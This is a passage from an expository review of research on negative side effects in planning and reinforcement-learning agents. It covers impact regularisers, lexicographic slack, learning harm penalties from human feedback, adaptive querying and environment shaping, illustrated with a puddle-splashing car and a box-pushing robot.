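R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b),

where R_spec is the reward that the designer specified, b is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state s deviates from it, and λ is again a weight. The baseline is usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, either from the start or just in the last step.

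Two well-known measures of deviation are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. Relative reachability is the average reduction in how reachable states are, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase scores badly because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals.

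With such a baseline, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. When harm is unavoidable, a high λ therefore leads to inaction, as a high penalty on splashes does. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant whose controller incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Every possible reaction produces some waste, which is harmless for some reactions and toxic for others, but the penalty counts only mass. If λ is high, the plant doesn't run. If λ is low, it may run on a reaction that releases mostly toxic waste, even though another reaction would avoid the toxic harm.

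In a chaotic environment, even the smallest action changes everything that follows, so every action deviates greatly from the baseline. The penalty then does little to rank the actions, but it makes each of them score worse than doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

Inaction is not always safe either. A car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash, and a regulariser that uses inaction as its baseline would penalise the car for steering to avoid the crash. A penalty on the harm itself avoids this mistake. If stopping did more harm than route B, raising the penalty's weight would never make the fast car choose to stop.

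Designers often tune λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that if λ is lowered in fixed steps, the agent may jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. If the designer lowered the fast car's λ from 4 to 0.2 in one step, the car would go from staying at home to driving past the pedestrian, and the designer would never see it take route B.

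Changing the weight in smaller steps doesn't always help. Suppose staying at home costs 15 instead of 30. The car then takes route A if the weight is below 0.25 and stays at home if it is above. At 0.25 both options cost 15, while route B costs 15.25. No weight makes the car choose route B, even though B is a reasonable compromise that takes four more units of time than A and cuts the penalty by three quarters. A designer who wants that compromise has to specify it another way, for instance by requiring the car to travel and limiting its penalty to 5.

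The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues labels relative reachability and a later paper on attainable utility as indifferent to avoidability, but their 2022 paper lists both among the methods for avoidable harm. The label probably means less than it seems to, because the survey also applies it to the 2020 querying method of Zhang and colleagues, in which the robot stops working when harm is unavoidable.

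Impact regularisers can still favour a less harmful way to complete the task, because they give every action a penalty and can therefore rank one harmful route above another. How well that ranking reflects the harms people care about depends on the measure of deviation. The penalty weight, λ, affects whether the agent attempts the task at all.

The 2022 paper offers some indirect evidence. Saisubramanian and colleagues adapted relative reachability for comparison with their own method, replacing its measure of deviation with a learned model of the harm. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best balance in training. On problems with avoidable harm, this version did poorly however much feedback it received. With a perfect model of the harm, it did much better and sometimes came close to an agent that knew every side effect in advance. The experiment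 tests scalarisation more than impact regularisers, because the adapted version measured harm instead of reachability. It suggests that a good weight helps little without a good model of the harm.

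## How much task performance should be given up to reduce the harm?

A designer can limit the loss in task performance instead of the harm, and have the agent do as little harm as it can within that limit, which is called the slack. The agent can always meet this limit, because the policy that is best for the task loses no performance, but it may be unable to meet a limit on harm. The usual model is the lexicographic MDP, which *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) extended with slack.

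### Task first, harm second

Lexicographic order is the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. In a lexicographic MDP, the agent has several reward functions in order of priority and uses the second only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first. This strict version does little about side effects, since the fastest policy is often the only one of its speed. Slack loosens it. The agent may choose from every policy whose task value is within δ of the best:

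minimise H(π) subject to V*(s₀) − V_π(s₀) ≤ δ,

where H(π) is the expected total penalty of policy π, V_π(s₀) is its task value from the starting state, and V*(s₀) is the highest task value that any policy achieves.

Wray and colleagues considered a different trade-off, between a driver's travel time and the effort of driving by hand in a car that can steer itself only on some roads. In their model, the priorities can also change with the state. If the driver is tired, the priority is to use roads the car can handle alone, with no slack allowed. Otherwise, the priority is to use fast roads. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) develops this idea for agents that pass through several contexts, each with its own order of priorities.

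Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, applied the model to side effects, putting the assigned task first and the penalty for side effects second. Their 2022 paper gives three reasons for this order. First, the paper deals with harms mild enough for the task to take priority, though the order may have to change for dangerous harms. Second, the task and the penalty may be measured in different units, such as the time it takes to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. Third, a weighted sum needs a lot of tuning and doesn't guarantee any level of task performance, whereas slack directly limits how much performance can be lost.

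Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) give the same reasons in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* for teams of robots, where tuning weights is even harder. Their robots make too much noise when they push boxes over certain floors in adjacent rooms at the same time. Each robot has its own slack, which limits how much performance it can give up on its own task.

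The argument about units is only partly convincing. The agent never has to convert rug-cleaning into minutes, but a user who chooses a slack of 4 over a slack of 3 has decided that the extra reduction in harm is worth one more unit of time. The different harms also still need a common scale, such as 10 for splashing a pedestrian and 5 for splashing an empty pavement. Slack does make the user's decision easier to express, because a passenger may know that she can spare four minutes but not how many minutes she would give up to keep a pedestrian dry.

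Slack can also select policies that no weight selects. If the fast-only car's task penalty for staying at home is 15, no weight on the side-effect penalty makes it take route B, but a slack of 4 does. Wray and colleagues show that this can happen in lexicographic MDPs generally. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which no single reward function can represent a person's preferences in an MDP, so the designer needs two.

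In the same example, a slack of 5 allows the car to stay at home, which splashes nobody and has a task cost exactly 5 higher than the fastest trip. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a very high slack can let an agent abandon its task to reduce harm. A designer can prevent this by giving failure an infinite task cost, so that no finite slack allows it.

### What each unit of slack achieves

On the road network with puddles, the fastest trip takes 10 units of time. Suppose the car must reach its destination and slack applies to the total trip time, without discounting.

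| Slack | Longest trip allowed | Least penalty if the car can slow down | Least penalty if it can only drive fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 15 or more | 0 | 5 |

The car that can slow down uses its first unit of slack to do so beside the pedestrian, which halves the penalty. Two more units remove the penalties at the other puddles, and further slack has no effect. The fast-only car gains nothing until its slack reaches 4, which lets it switch to route B. Its penalty then stays at 5 no matter how much more slack it gets. Avoidable harm always reaches zero at some finite slack, while unavoidable harm levels off above zero.

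The algorithm that estimates slack returns infinity for the fast-only car, but a slack of 4 is enough for the largest possible reduction in the penalty. A planner can find this number by solving the problem in the opposite order, minimizing the penalty first and then the length of the trip. The lowest penalty of any policy that arrives is 5, and the shortest trip with that penalty is 14, which is 4 more than the fastest trip.

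The table assumes that the car always takes the same route. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein point out in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that choosing randomly can make better use of slack. With a slack of 2, the fast-only car could take route B half the time, which gives an expected trip of 12 units and an expected penalty of 12.5. With random choices, each unit of slack up to 4 lowers the expected penalty by 3.75.

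As with a limit on the expected penalty, single trips can exceed the cap. Half the time, the car arrives two units later than the passenger agreed to. A designer who wants every trip to stay within the slack has to rule out policies that make random choices. That makes planning harder, because finding the best policy that makes no random choices is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient for all large problems.

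Saisubramanian and colleagues measured the effect of slack in simulation, but only for avoidable harm. They varied it from 40% to 100% of the value their algorithm returned, for the box-pushing robot and the car among puddles. More slack tended to reduce the average penalty, and the task cost changed only slightly. When harm was unavoidable, their learning robots had a single slack value, so the experiments don't show at what slack the penalty levels off.

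### A tolerance for every action

Wray and colleagues' algorithm doesn't add up the loss over a whole trip. It solves the task first, then removes the actions that lose too much in each state. Let Q₁(s, a) be the expected task reward if the agent takes action a in state s and does the task as well as possible afterwards. The agent may use

A₂(s) = {a : max over a′ of Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η}, with η = (1 − γ)δ,

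and it picks the actions in A₂(s) that lead to the lowest expected penalty. The factor 1 − γ, where γ is the discount, covers the worst case, in which the agent loses η at every step forever. The discounted total of those losses is η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ. Wray and colleagues prove that the agent therefore never loses more than δ from any state.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove a similar bound for agents that learn by trial and error. Once learning has settled, a tolerance of τ for each action reduces performance on the first objective by at most τ/(1 − γ).

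The guarantee is very restrictive, because avoiding a side effect usually takes a few large losses rather than a small one at every step. If the discount is 0.95, as in Saisubramanian and colleagues' experiments, and the slack is 4, the tolerance is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Slowing down at a puddle loses a whole unit, so the rule forbids it, even though the slack is large enough for the car to slow down at all three puddles. The car may slow down only if the slack is at least 20, twice the length of the fastest trip, and it may then do so everywhere. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the tolerance is zero whatever the slack.

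The rule also conflicts with the algorithm that estimates slack. Under the rule, the losses on a trip of T steps add up to at most (1 − γᵀ)δ, which is always less than δ. But if δ is the minimum slack that avoids the harm, every harm-free policy loses at least δ, so the rule, taken literally, excludes all the harmless policies that the slack was meant to permit. Saisubramanian and colleagues state this rule and set the slack with this algorithm, yet their agents reduced harm considerably, so their planner presumably applied the slack more loosely.

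Wray and colleagues accept that designers can relax the tolerance in practice, but the total loss may then exceed its limit. If a passenger allows a slack of 1 and the car applies the full slack in every state, the car slows down at all three puddles and arrives three units late.

Later papers mostly criticize the rule. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, write that keeping the guarantee generally requires less slack than users want. Miura and colleagues report that the resulting policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best ones. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) describes the same weakness in a related setting. In one of its examples, an agent earns a reward of 0 if it has to satisfy a constraint at every step, but 1/2 if it has to satisfy the constraint only in expectation over the whole task.

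Miura and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the slack to the expected total from the start. Their planner finds the lowest expected task cost, adds the slack to get a cap, and then minimises the penalty under that cap. They prove that the best policy is certain to reach the goal if at least one policy is certain to reach it and every policy that might not reach it has an infinite task cost. The second condition also means that even a large slack doesn't allow the agent to skip the task.

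### Pushing a box when every path does harm

The penalties in the road network are known, but an agent often has to learn penalties from people. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested several ways to do this with their box-pushing robot, on five maps of 15 by 15 squares. Every action took one unit of time. Pushing the box over one type of surface did severe harm, with a penalty of 10, and pushing it over another did mild harm, with a penalty of 5. The results are averages over 100 trials.

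Their algorithm returned no finite slack for the maps without a clean path, so they set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost, because the slack for avoidable harm was typically within 15%. That is a weak basis for problems of a different kind. The fast-only car on the road network needs a slack of 40% to reduce the harm at all, and with 15% it would still drive past the pedestrian. The experiment therefore compares ways of learning about harm at one level of slack, and doesn't show how much slack is worth giving.

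In the benchmark condition, the robot asked about randomly chosen actions and received the exact penalty for each. People can rarely give exact penalties, so the other kinds of human feedback only distinguished acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. With that feedback, the robot gave every unacceptable action the maximum penalty of 10.

Strict approval, in which the person rejects mild and severe harm alike, worked less well when every path caused some harm. When a harmless path exists, exaggerating the penalty for mild surfaces makes no difference because the robot never touches them. But suppose that one path crosses four severe squares and another crosses five mild ones. If the true penalty is 10 for a severe square and 5 for a mild one, the paths total 40 and 25. The robot has learned a penalty of 10 for both kinds, which makes the totals 40 and 50, so it takes the path that does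 more harm.

In lenient approval, the person rejects only severe harm. The robot in this example would correctly take the mild path. But it would also cross eight mild squares to avoid a single severe one, for a penalty of 40 instead of 10. Saisubramanian and colleagues found that lenient approval performed about as well as it had with avoidable harm, where performance was already limited because the robot didn't learn about mild harm.

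Corrections, in which the person steps in and names a better or least harmful action, also worked. They needed few samples but required constant supervision.

With demonstrations, a person shows the robot complete trips, and the robot penalises its own actions wherever they differ. When harm was avoidable, this didn't always minimise the penalty, even when the robot saw more trips, because it learned nothing about places the person hadn't visited. When harm was unavoidable, demonstrations matched the other methods, even though they don't tell the robot how severe a harm is any more than strict approval does. A likely explanation is that a person who has to cross one of two bad surfaces shows the robot the less harmful one. Corrections contain the same kind of comparison. The robot may not need to know the size of each penalty as long as it learns which harm is less severe.

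The robot could also learn without a person, by exploring in a simulator that returned the penalty after each action. It followed its usual policy but tried a random action with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. On maps with unavoidable harm, exploration did as well as random queries with exact penalties. A simulator that returns penalties of 5 and 10 distinguishes mild harm from severe harm, but a person has to set those penalties.

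Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude from these results that their approach can effectively reduce both avoidable and unavoidable harm. In discussing its limitations, however, they refer to the same results and write that changing the policy may not reduce unavoidable harm by much. Both conclusions can be true, because a robot that learns well may get close to the least harmful path and still do a lot of harm, as it must if a rug covers the entire floor. Changing the environment could reduce the harm further.

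The learning problem was also easy. The robot predicted the penalty from only two features, the type of surface and whether it was pushing the box, which gives six combinations. A household has far more features, and the robot would have to learn which ones matter.

### Choosing how to ask

Different kinds of feedback have different weaknesses, so an agent might do better by combining them. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method for choosing where to ask for feedback and which kind to ask for. The robot can use seven kinds. Three are approval, corrections and demonstrations, which work much as before. Two more are annotated versions of approval and corrections, in which the person also says whether the harm is mild or severe. In the other two, the person picks the safer of two actions, or the robot records where the person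 is looking.

The robot first groups similar states into clusters, for example all the states with a vase on a carpet. After each round of feedback, it compares the answers with what it had predicted, and it takes more of its next questions from the clusters where its predictions were most wrong. It then chooses the kind of feedback f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε)).

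Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in that form, and C(f) is the effort it takes. V_f measures how far the robot's predictions differ from the answers after it has learned from f. (The paper calls this information gain, but smaller values are better, so it appears in the denominator.) The second term grows with the number of rounds t and shrinks with n_f, the number of times the robot has received that kind of feedback, so the robot occasionally returns to kinds it has rarely received. The constant ε prevents division by zero.

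Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated environments, with penalties of 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. Harm was unavoidable in two of them:

- In a city, a robot damages grass by driving over it, and does severe harm if the grass has a puddle on it.
- In a room with vases, breaking one on a carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. The robot's moves succeed only 80% of the time.

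In the other two environments, the agent can avoid harm. In one, a robot pushes a box through hazardous zones but can wrap the box first, at a cost of one unit. In the other, the Atari game *Freeway*, a chicken crosses a road among ten cars, and each collision sends it back.

The averages for task cost, where lower is better, show how much each agent gave up.

| Agent | City (unavoidable) | Vases (unavoidable) | Box (avoidable) | Freeway (avoidable) |
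|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 61,661 |
| Knows every penalty | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 | 3,760 |
| Earlier method for choosing feedback | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 | 71,717 |
| Adaptive querying | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 1,727 |

Compared with ignoring side effects, adaptive querying raised the task cost by about 36% in the city, 75% with the vases and 16% with the box. The city figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 13.7. In Freeway, avoiding harm greatly reduced the task cost, because a chicken that is hit has to start again.

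A 75% increase in task cost is substantial, although Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method reduces harm without substantially affecting the task. Their agents had no slack, or limit on the extra task cost. They minimised an equally weighted sum of task cost and penalty, so a detour of up to ten moves was worthwhile to avoid one severe harm. A slack of 15%, as in the box-pushing experiments, would have ruled out increases as large as the average in both environments with unavoidable harm.

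Adaptive querying's penalties were similar to or lower than those of the other learning methods in all four environments. The earlier method in the table had a lower task cost than adaptive querying in every environment except Freeway, but it did more harm, especially when harm was unavoidable. Anand and Saisubramanian attribute the extra harm to the fact that the earlier method didn't fully represent mild and severe penalties.

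Other results make the case for learning severity less clear. Annotated approval performed about as well as plain approval, even though only the annotated version includes how bad each harm is. Both needed many samples, so the difficulty may have been covering enough situations rather than a lack of detail. Having a simulated person pick the safer of two actions was less effective than corrections. These choices could have shown which harms were less severe, but the simulated person chose at random when both actions were unsafe.

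The best order of questions also depended on the task. Asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better in the box task, but the reverse order worked better in the vase task, which supports letting the robot choose as it goes. All of this assumes that people answer immediately and accurately, and the experiments used simulated feedback, apart from recordings of people playing Freeway.

### Spending all the slack for very little

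A lexicographic agent gives no weight to delay within the slack. Suppose route B had a penalty of 19 instead of 5. With a slack of 4, the fast-only car would still take it, making the trip 40% longer to reduce the penalty from 20 to 19. A car that added time and penalty with equal weights would stay on route A, because its total is 30 and route B's is 33.

Saisubramanian and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In their example, an agent needs a slack of half the task's optimal value to avoid harm completely, but a slack of a quarter would leave a penalty of only three. Their method uses the full half, although many users would consider that a poor trade-off. It chooses the policy that is better for the task only when two policies have exactly the same expected penalty. Learned penalties make this worse, because two routes that do the same harm will seldom have exactly the same estimated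 penalty. An error of 0.1 could then send the car on a detour that doesn't reduce harm.

The problem also arises when an agent puts norms before its task. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes agents that put obeying norms before reward, with a tolerance for small violations. In its example, an agent with no tolerance picks an action with a reward of 10 and no expected violation. A tolerance of 0.2 lets it accept an expected violation of 0.2 for a reward of 15, and a tolerance of 1 would let it choose an action with a reward of 20. An expert has to decide which tolerance is right.

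One remedy is to keep the cap on delay but have the car also weigh delay within it. Among the routes that the slack allows, the car would minimise the penalty plus the delay multiplied by a small weight. With a weight of 1, it would take a four-unit detour to reduce the penalty by 15 but not by 1. The designer must then decide how much delay a reduction in the penalty is worth, which slack was meant to avoid, but a badly chosen weight does less damage when the cap still limits the delay.

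Saisubramanian and colleagues propose showing the user several solutions with different slack values. A passenger in the car that can slow down could see that one unit of delay removes half the penalty and that the next two remove a quarter each. A passenger in the fast-only car would see that a delay of up to three units achieves nothing, that four units remove three quarters of the penalty, and that a longer delay doesn't help further. The passengers wouldn't need to know what weight to put on a splash, but they would depend on the car having learned the penalties correctly.

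## When should the agent stop, ask, or have its environment changed?

Showing passengers what each amount of slack achieves is useful only if the car should make the trip at all. Two research groups disagree about what an agent should do when every way of completing its task does harm. Zhang and colleagues have their robot ask its owner about possible changes and, if it proves that no safe policy exists, "terminate and inform the human that it cannot achieve the goal safely". Saisubramanian and colleagues object that this doesn't suit users who expect the agent to finish its task and minimize the unavoidable harm. Their agents always finish, and do the least harm that the slack allows.

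### Splashed water

Suppose the owner of the car that can only drive fast dislikes any spattering, even on empty pavement. Under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, the car would stay at home because both routes have a puddle. Under the rule of Saisubramanian and colleagues with a slack of 4, it would take route B and wet some empty pavement. Most owners would presumably prefer a slightly wet pavement to no trip, so the objection is reasonable for mild harm.

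The robot described by Zhang and colleagues asks its owner before it stops. An owner who doesn't mind wet pavement can say so, and the robot goes ahead. But the robot accepts only "yes" or "no", while the owner may mean "only if there is no other way". She may forbid a change because she assumes that a harmless route exists. The robot also has no measure of severity, so it can't tell her that route B does a quarter of the harm of route A.

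A robot could fix much of this by asking again after it has proved that no safe policy exists. It already knows which permissions would open a route, and the owner now knows that she has to choose between some harm and no trip. The method of Saisubramanian and colleagues also involves the user when harm is unavoidable, by having her set the slack, but the slack only determines how much delay she will accept. With a slack below 4, the fast car drives past the pedestrian on route A, however bad the splash would be.

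### Dangerous harm

When the harm is dangerous, Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that they may have to put avoiding it ahead of completing the task. The result then depends on whether the agent may refuse the task. If the car has to arrive, it takes the least harmful route, however long, but if it may refuse, it stays at home, since that harms nobody. The two groups' positions therefore lead to much the same behaviour here.

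A rule that puts avoiding harm strictly ahead of every other goal would prevent most driving. A car going faster than walking pace can't avoid hitting a child who runs into the road at the last second, and walking pace is too slow to be useful (World Economic Forum, 2018).

A harm-first rule therefore needs a tolerance, much as a task-first rule needs slack. Suppose the fast car has a one in a million chance of injuring someone on route A and a one in 100 million chance on route B, and the designer allows one in 10 million per trip. The car then has to take route B, even if the passenger is in a hurry. If route B is closed, the car can't make the trip. Splashes can still rank below the task, so the car first rules out routes with too high a risk of injury, then applies the passenger's slack, and then tries to avoid splashing people. The designer has to decide which harms rank above the task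 and how much risk of them to allow.

Stopping is also much easier before a task than during it. Zhang and colleagues' robot decides before it moves, so stopping leaves the building unchanged. A car that detects danger partway through a trip has to stop somewhere. The Waymo taxi that stopped in front of flood water in San Francisco, for example, blocked a lane. Once a car is moving, stopping may itself do harm, so the car has to compare it with its other options.

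A moving car cannot always ask a person what to do. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes a simulator study in which people riding in automated cars got seven seconds' warning of a stopped vehicle. They still swerved and braked too hard and failed to check their blind spots. In other studies, people who had been riding blindfolded needed five or six seconds to assess the situation after the blindfold came off, and up to a minute to drive as well as someone who had never worn one. Goodall concludes that the computer will often have to act without a person's approval. The car's owner or regulator therefore has to decide beforehand how much harm is acceptable.

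### Unavoidable collisions

A car that can no longer avoid a crash could use a model of crash severity to choose the least harmful option. Goodall notes that this assumes the car should minimise total injury, expressed as a number. Such a car might consistently hit a sport utility vehicle instead of a smaller car, or a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, which penalises people for protecting themselves. It would also ignore fault. In Goodall's main example, a distracted driver is about to hit a self-driving car from behind while a pedestrian is crossing in front of it. If the self-driving car pulls aside, the driver may hit the pedestrian. A car that minimised total injury would stay where it was to shield the pedestrian, even if the impact paralysed its passenger. Goodall expects most people would find this unacceptable.

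Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that such dilemmas misdescribe driving. They are modelled on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The person deciding makes one choice and knows the outcome of each option, whereas a car makes a long series of choices based on incomplete information and probabilities. Robohub's *slow down that runaway ethical trolley* adds that a car can't know exactly how many people are in the next vehicle or accurately predict their injuries. It concedes that systems designed to intervene just before a crash could face such dilemmas, and notes that some are already on the market and saving lives. Although a car will rarely choose between known victims, it still needs a penalty for each kind of collision in order to weigh probabilities, and Roff herself wants more scrutiny of how engineers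 choose a car's objectives and trade-offs.

### Changing the surroundings

In environment shaping, somebody changes the agent's surroundings so that its actions do less harm, whereas stopping, asking and minimising all leave the surroundings as they are. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed a procedure for this in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), and Saisubramanian and colleagues developed it further in their 2022 paper. The procedure involves the agent and an environment designer, who is usually the user. The two share only a description of the environment, such as a map, and examples of the agent's behaviour. The agent doesn't need to know about side effects.

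1. The agent finds its best policy for the task and gives the designer several sample trajectories.
2. The designer works out the agent's policy from these samples and estimates the penalty. If the penalty is within the designer's tolerance, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the designer scores every available change, including no change, and tentatively makes the one with the highest score. If no change scores highest, the process ends.
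4. The agent plans again. If it can no longer complete the task within its slack, the designer undoes the change and tries another. If it can, it shares new trajectories and the process returns to step 2.

The designer finally keeps whichever tested arrangement had the lowest penalty. The score for a change ω is

U(ω) = H(π, E) − H(π, E_ω) − C(ω),

where H(π, E) is the penalty for the agent's policy π in the current environment E, E_ω is the environment after the change, and C(ω) is the cost of the change, in the same units as the penalty.

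Suppose the fast car is taking route A, and the council can drain any puddle at a cost of 2.

| Puddles drained | Reduction in penalty | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one beside the pedestrian | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All three on route A | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| The one on route B | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| All four | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The council drains the three puddles on route A. The car plans again, still arrives in 10 units of time, and no longer splashes anything.

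If draining a puddle cost 30, no change would be worth making for a single trip. Over ten trips, however, draining the three puddles would cost 90 and prevent a total penalty of 200. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein allow the designer to spread the cost over many trips and to add up the benefits for many agents. They suggest that lowering the speed limit on a road with potholes may be the better change if few cars use it, and that filling the potholes may be better if many do.

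The agent has to plan again in step 4 because the scores are based on the assumption that it will keep its current policy. If the owner of a box-pushing robot blocks off a rug, the robot may take another path and knock over a vase. The designer learns this only from the new trajectories.

Even a successful change may protect people only while the agent follows its best policy. With a slack of 4, the fast car may still take route B and spatter water there. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call a change robust if every policy within the slack keeps the harm within the designer's tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, the council would have to drain all four puddles to make its change robust.

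### Why shaping can remove unavoidable harm

Shaping works because N(ζ, E), the probability of harm, depends on the environment E as well as on the trajectory ζ. Suppose a rug covers the whole floor of the room where the robot pushes its box, so N is above zero for every trajectory that completes the task. If the owner lays a protective sheet over the rug, N falls to zero for those same trajectories. Learning about the rug would not have helped, because every trajectory that completes the task would still have risked harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues write that shaping can eliminate harm that was unavoidable in the original environment, while learning from feedback can't.

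The sheet also doesn't slow the robot down. Its model of the task doesn't include the rug, so covering the rug has no effect on its plan. Saisubramanian and colleagues call such a change policy-preserving, and prove that a change has this property if it alters only features that don't affect the agent's policy. Because the agent's behavior stays the same, it doesn't need any slack.

Shaping the environment can remove harm only where a suitable change is available. An owner can protect a rug, but can't do much for the ants in the path of an outdoor delivery robot.

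### Box-pushing with 24 possible changes

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested shaping with a box-pushing robot on a 15-by-15 grid. The robot's moves succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise took it to the right. Pushing the box over a rug or knocking over a vase had a penalty of 5. The designer could choose from 24 changes, such as covering the rug, removing it, moving the vase to a corner, or blocking access to either. The penalty to the designer was 0.4 per unit of area for removing the rug, 1 for moving the vase, and 0.2 per unit for the other changes. The slack and the designer's tolerance were both zero, so the designer's change had to remove all the harm without slowing the robot down.

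The designer needed at most five sample trajectories to find a suitable change. Shaping the environment worked about as well when harm was unavoidable as when it was avoidable. In the tests with avoidable harm, the designer tried at most six of the 24 changes. A version that considered only three changes, chosen to differ from one another, reduced harm about as well.

This is good evidence that the procedure works, but the conditions were favourable. The list included a complete remedy, covering the rug. For a rug of 20 units, this would carry a penalty of 4, less than the penalty for pushing the box over it once. The designer was also a program with an exact model of the penalties. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein left testing with people, who might choose different changes, to later work.

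In the 2022 paper, the researchers also compared shaping with a robot that learned from 500 pieces of feedback but failed to reduce the harm. That robot had no slack, so it had to ignore any feedback that would have lengthened its trip, and its model didn't record where the rug was. The comparison shows that shaping can help an agent that can neither take a detour nor recognise the harm. It is weak evidence on whether shaping is better than feedback for an agent that can do both.

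In a second experiment, the designer was a road authority that could fill potholes or lower speed limits. The harm was avoidable, and the car had a slack of 25%. After seeing ten trajectories, the designer removed all the harm if it considered every change, but some harm remained if it considered only four changes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also ran a version with 10 to 300 cars. Feedback sometimes did about as well as shaping when there were few cars, but somebody had to supervise each car separately. With 300 cars, the designer took about 750 seconds to find a change, or about 490 if it considered only half the options.

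### Limits of shaping

To change the agent's environment, the designer must control it, have the skill to alter it, and understand the agent well enough to predict its behaviour from a few trajectories. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this can take a lot of a user's time, especially if there are many possible changes or each involves many steps. The agent also has to plan again for every change the designer tries, which is slow if its model is large.

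A change to the environment that helps with one task can hinder another. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid this problem by studying an agent that repeats the same task. They note that a permanent change could hinder later tasks or cause new side effects, and that even a temporary one could affect other agents in the same place. Their procedure doesn't check for these effects. For instance, a sheet that protects the rug from the robot might trip a person, and the designer would notice only if the penalty for side effects included falls.

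Companies do change buildings to suit machines. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite Amazon, which covered warehouse skylights to reduce glare and redirected the air conditioning to help its robots. But Amazon did this to make the robots work better, so the example doesn't show that companies would pay as readily to protect other people from side effects.

### What users say they would accept

Some harm may remain after all this, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Saisubramanian summarised a user study that asked people about a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car and received 183 valid responses. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give detailed figures for what appears to be the same study, although they count 180 valid responses for each machine. In both accounts, the researchers recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and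 invited 300 of them to the main survey. They invited only people over 30, who are less likely to answer carelessly.

| Response | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% (water sprayed on a wall) | 88% (bumpy ride over potholes); 57% (hard braking at stop signs) |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust is unaffected | 52% | 51% |
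| Trust may fall if the side effect continues | 34% | 43% |
| Would install something to reduce it | 74% (a protective sheet) | 92.5% (a pothole sensor) |

Most respondents would put up with these side effects, but far fewer accepted hard braking than a bumpy ride, and a substantial minority expected to lose trust if nothing improved. The results on installing equipment are less clear, because the pothole sensor limits the car's speed and so changes the car more than its surroundings. The sheet is a better test of shaping the environment. Of those who would install one, 64% would pay $10 for it, which is just under half of all respondents.

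All of these side effects happen to the user, who gets a wet wall or a rough ride. No survey question covered whether people would accept a car that splashed strangers. The side effects were also avoidable, at least in the driving questions, because a car can slow down for potholes and brake gently. The results therefore don't show how people would respond to unavoidable harm or to harm to other people.

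### Accepting harm on someone else's behalf

This gap matters for Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's argument that a side effect is not a sign of misaligned values if the user has knowingly accepted it as unavoidable.

The argument works well when the user is the one harmed. If a robot can't move a box without dirtying her rug, she is entitled to accept that. But she needs to know that the harm is unavoidable. If the robot merely failed to find a clean path, she has accepted the harm because of a mistake, and the continuing harm is a sign that something is wrong with the robot's model.

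It works less well for the puddle, where the passenger accepts the splash but a pedestrian gets wet. The car's behaviour may match the passenger's values perfectly, but the passenger may not care about pedestrians. An accepted side effect is therefore weak evidence of a mismatch between an agent and its user, and very weak evidence of whether the agent treats other people acceptably.

The formal model has the same limitation. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the penalty depend on the user's tolerance but no one else's. If the user doesn't mind splashing pedestrians, the penalty can be low, and a car that minimises it will make little effort to avoid splashing them. In their experiments, the researchers themselves chose the higher penalty for splashing a pedestrian.

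Shaping can also shift the burden onto other people. The council could stop the splashing by moving the bus stop away from the puddle, but everyone who uses it might have to walk further. The designer's score includes that inconvenience only if the designer chooses to count it. A road authority is more likely to count it than the car's owner, which is a reason to make a public body the designer when the side effects harm the public.

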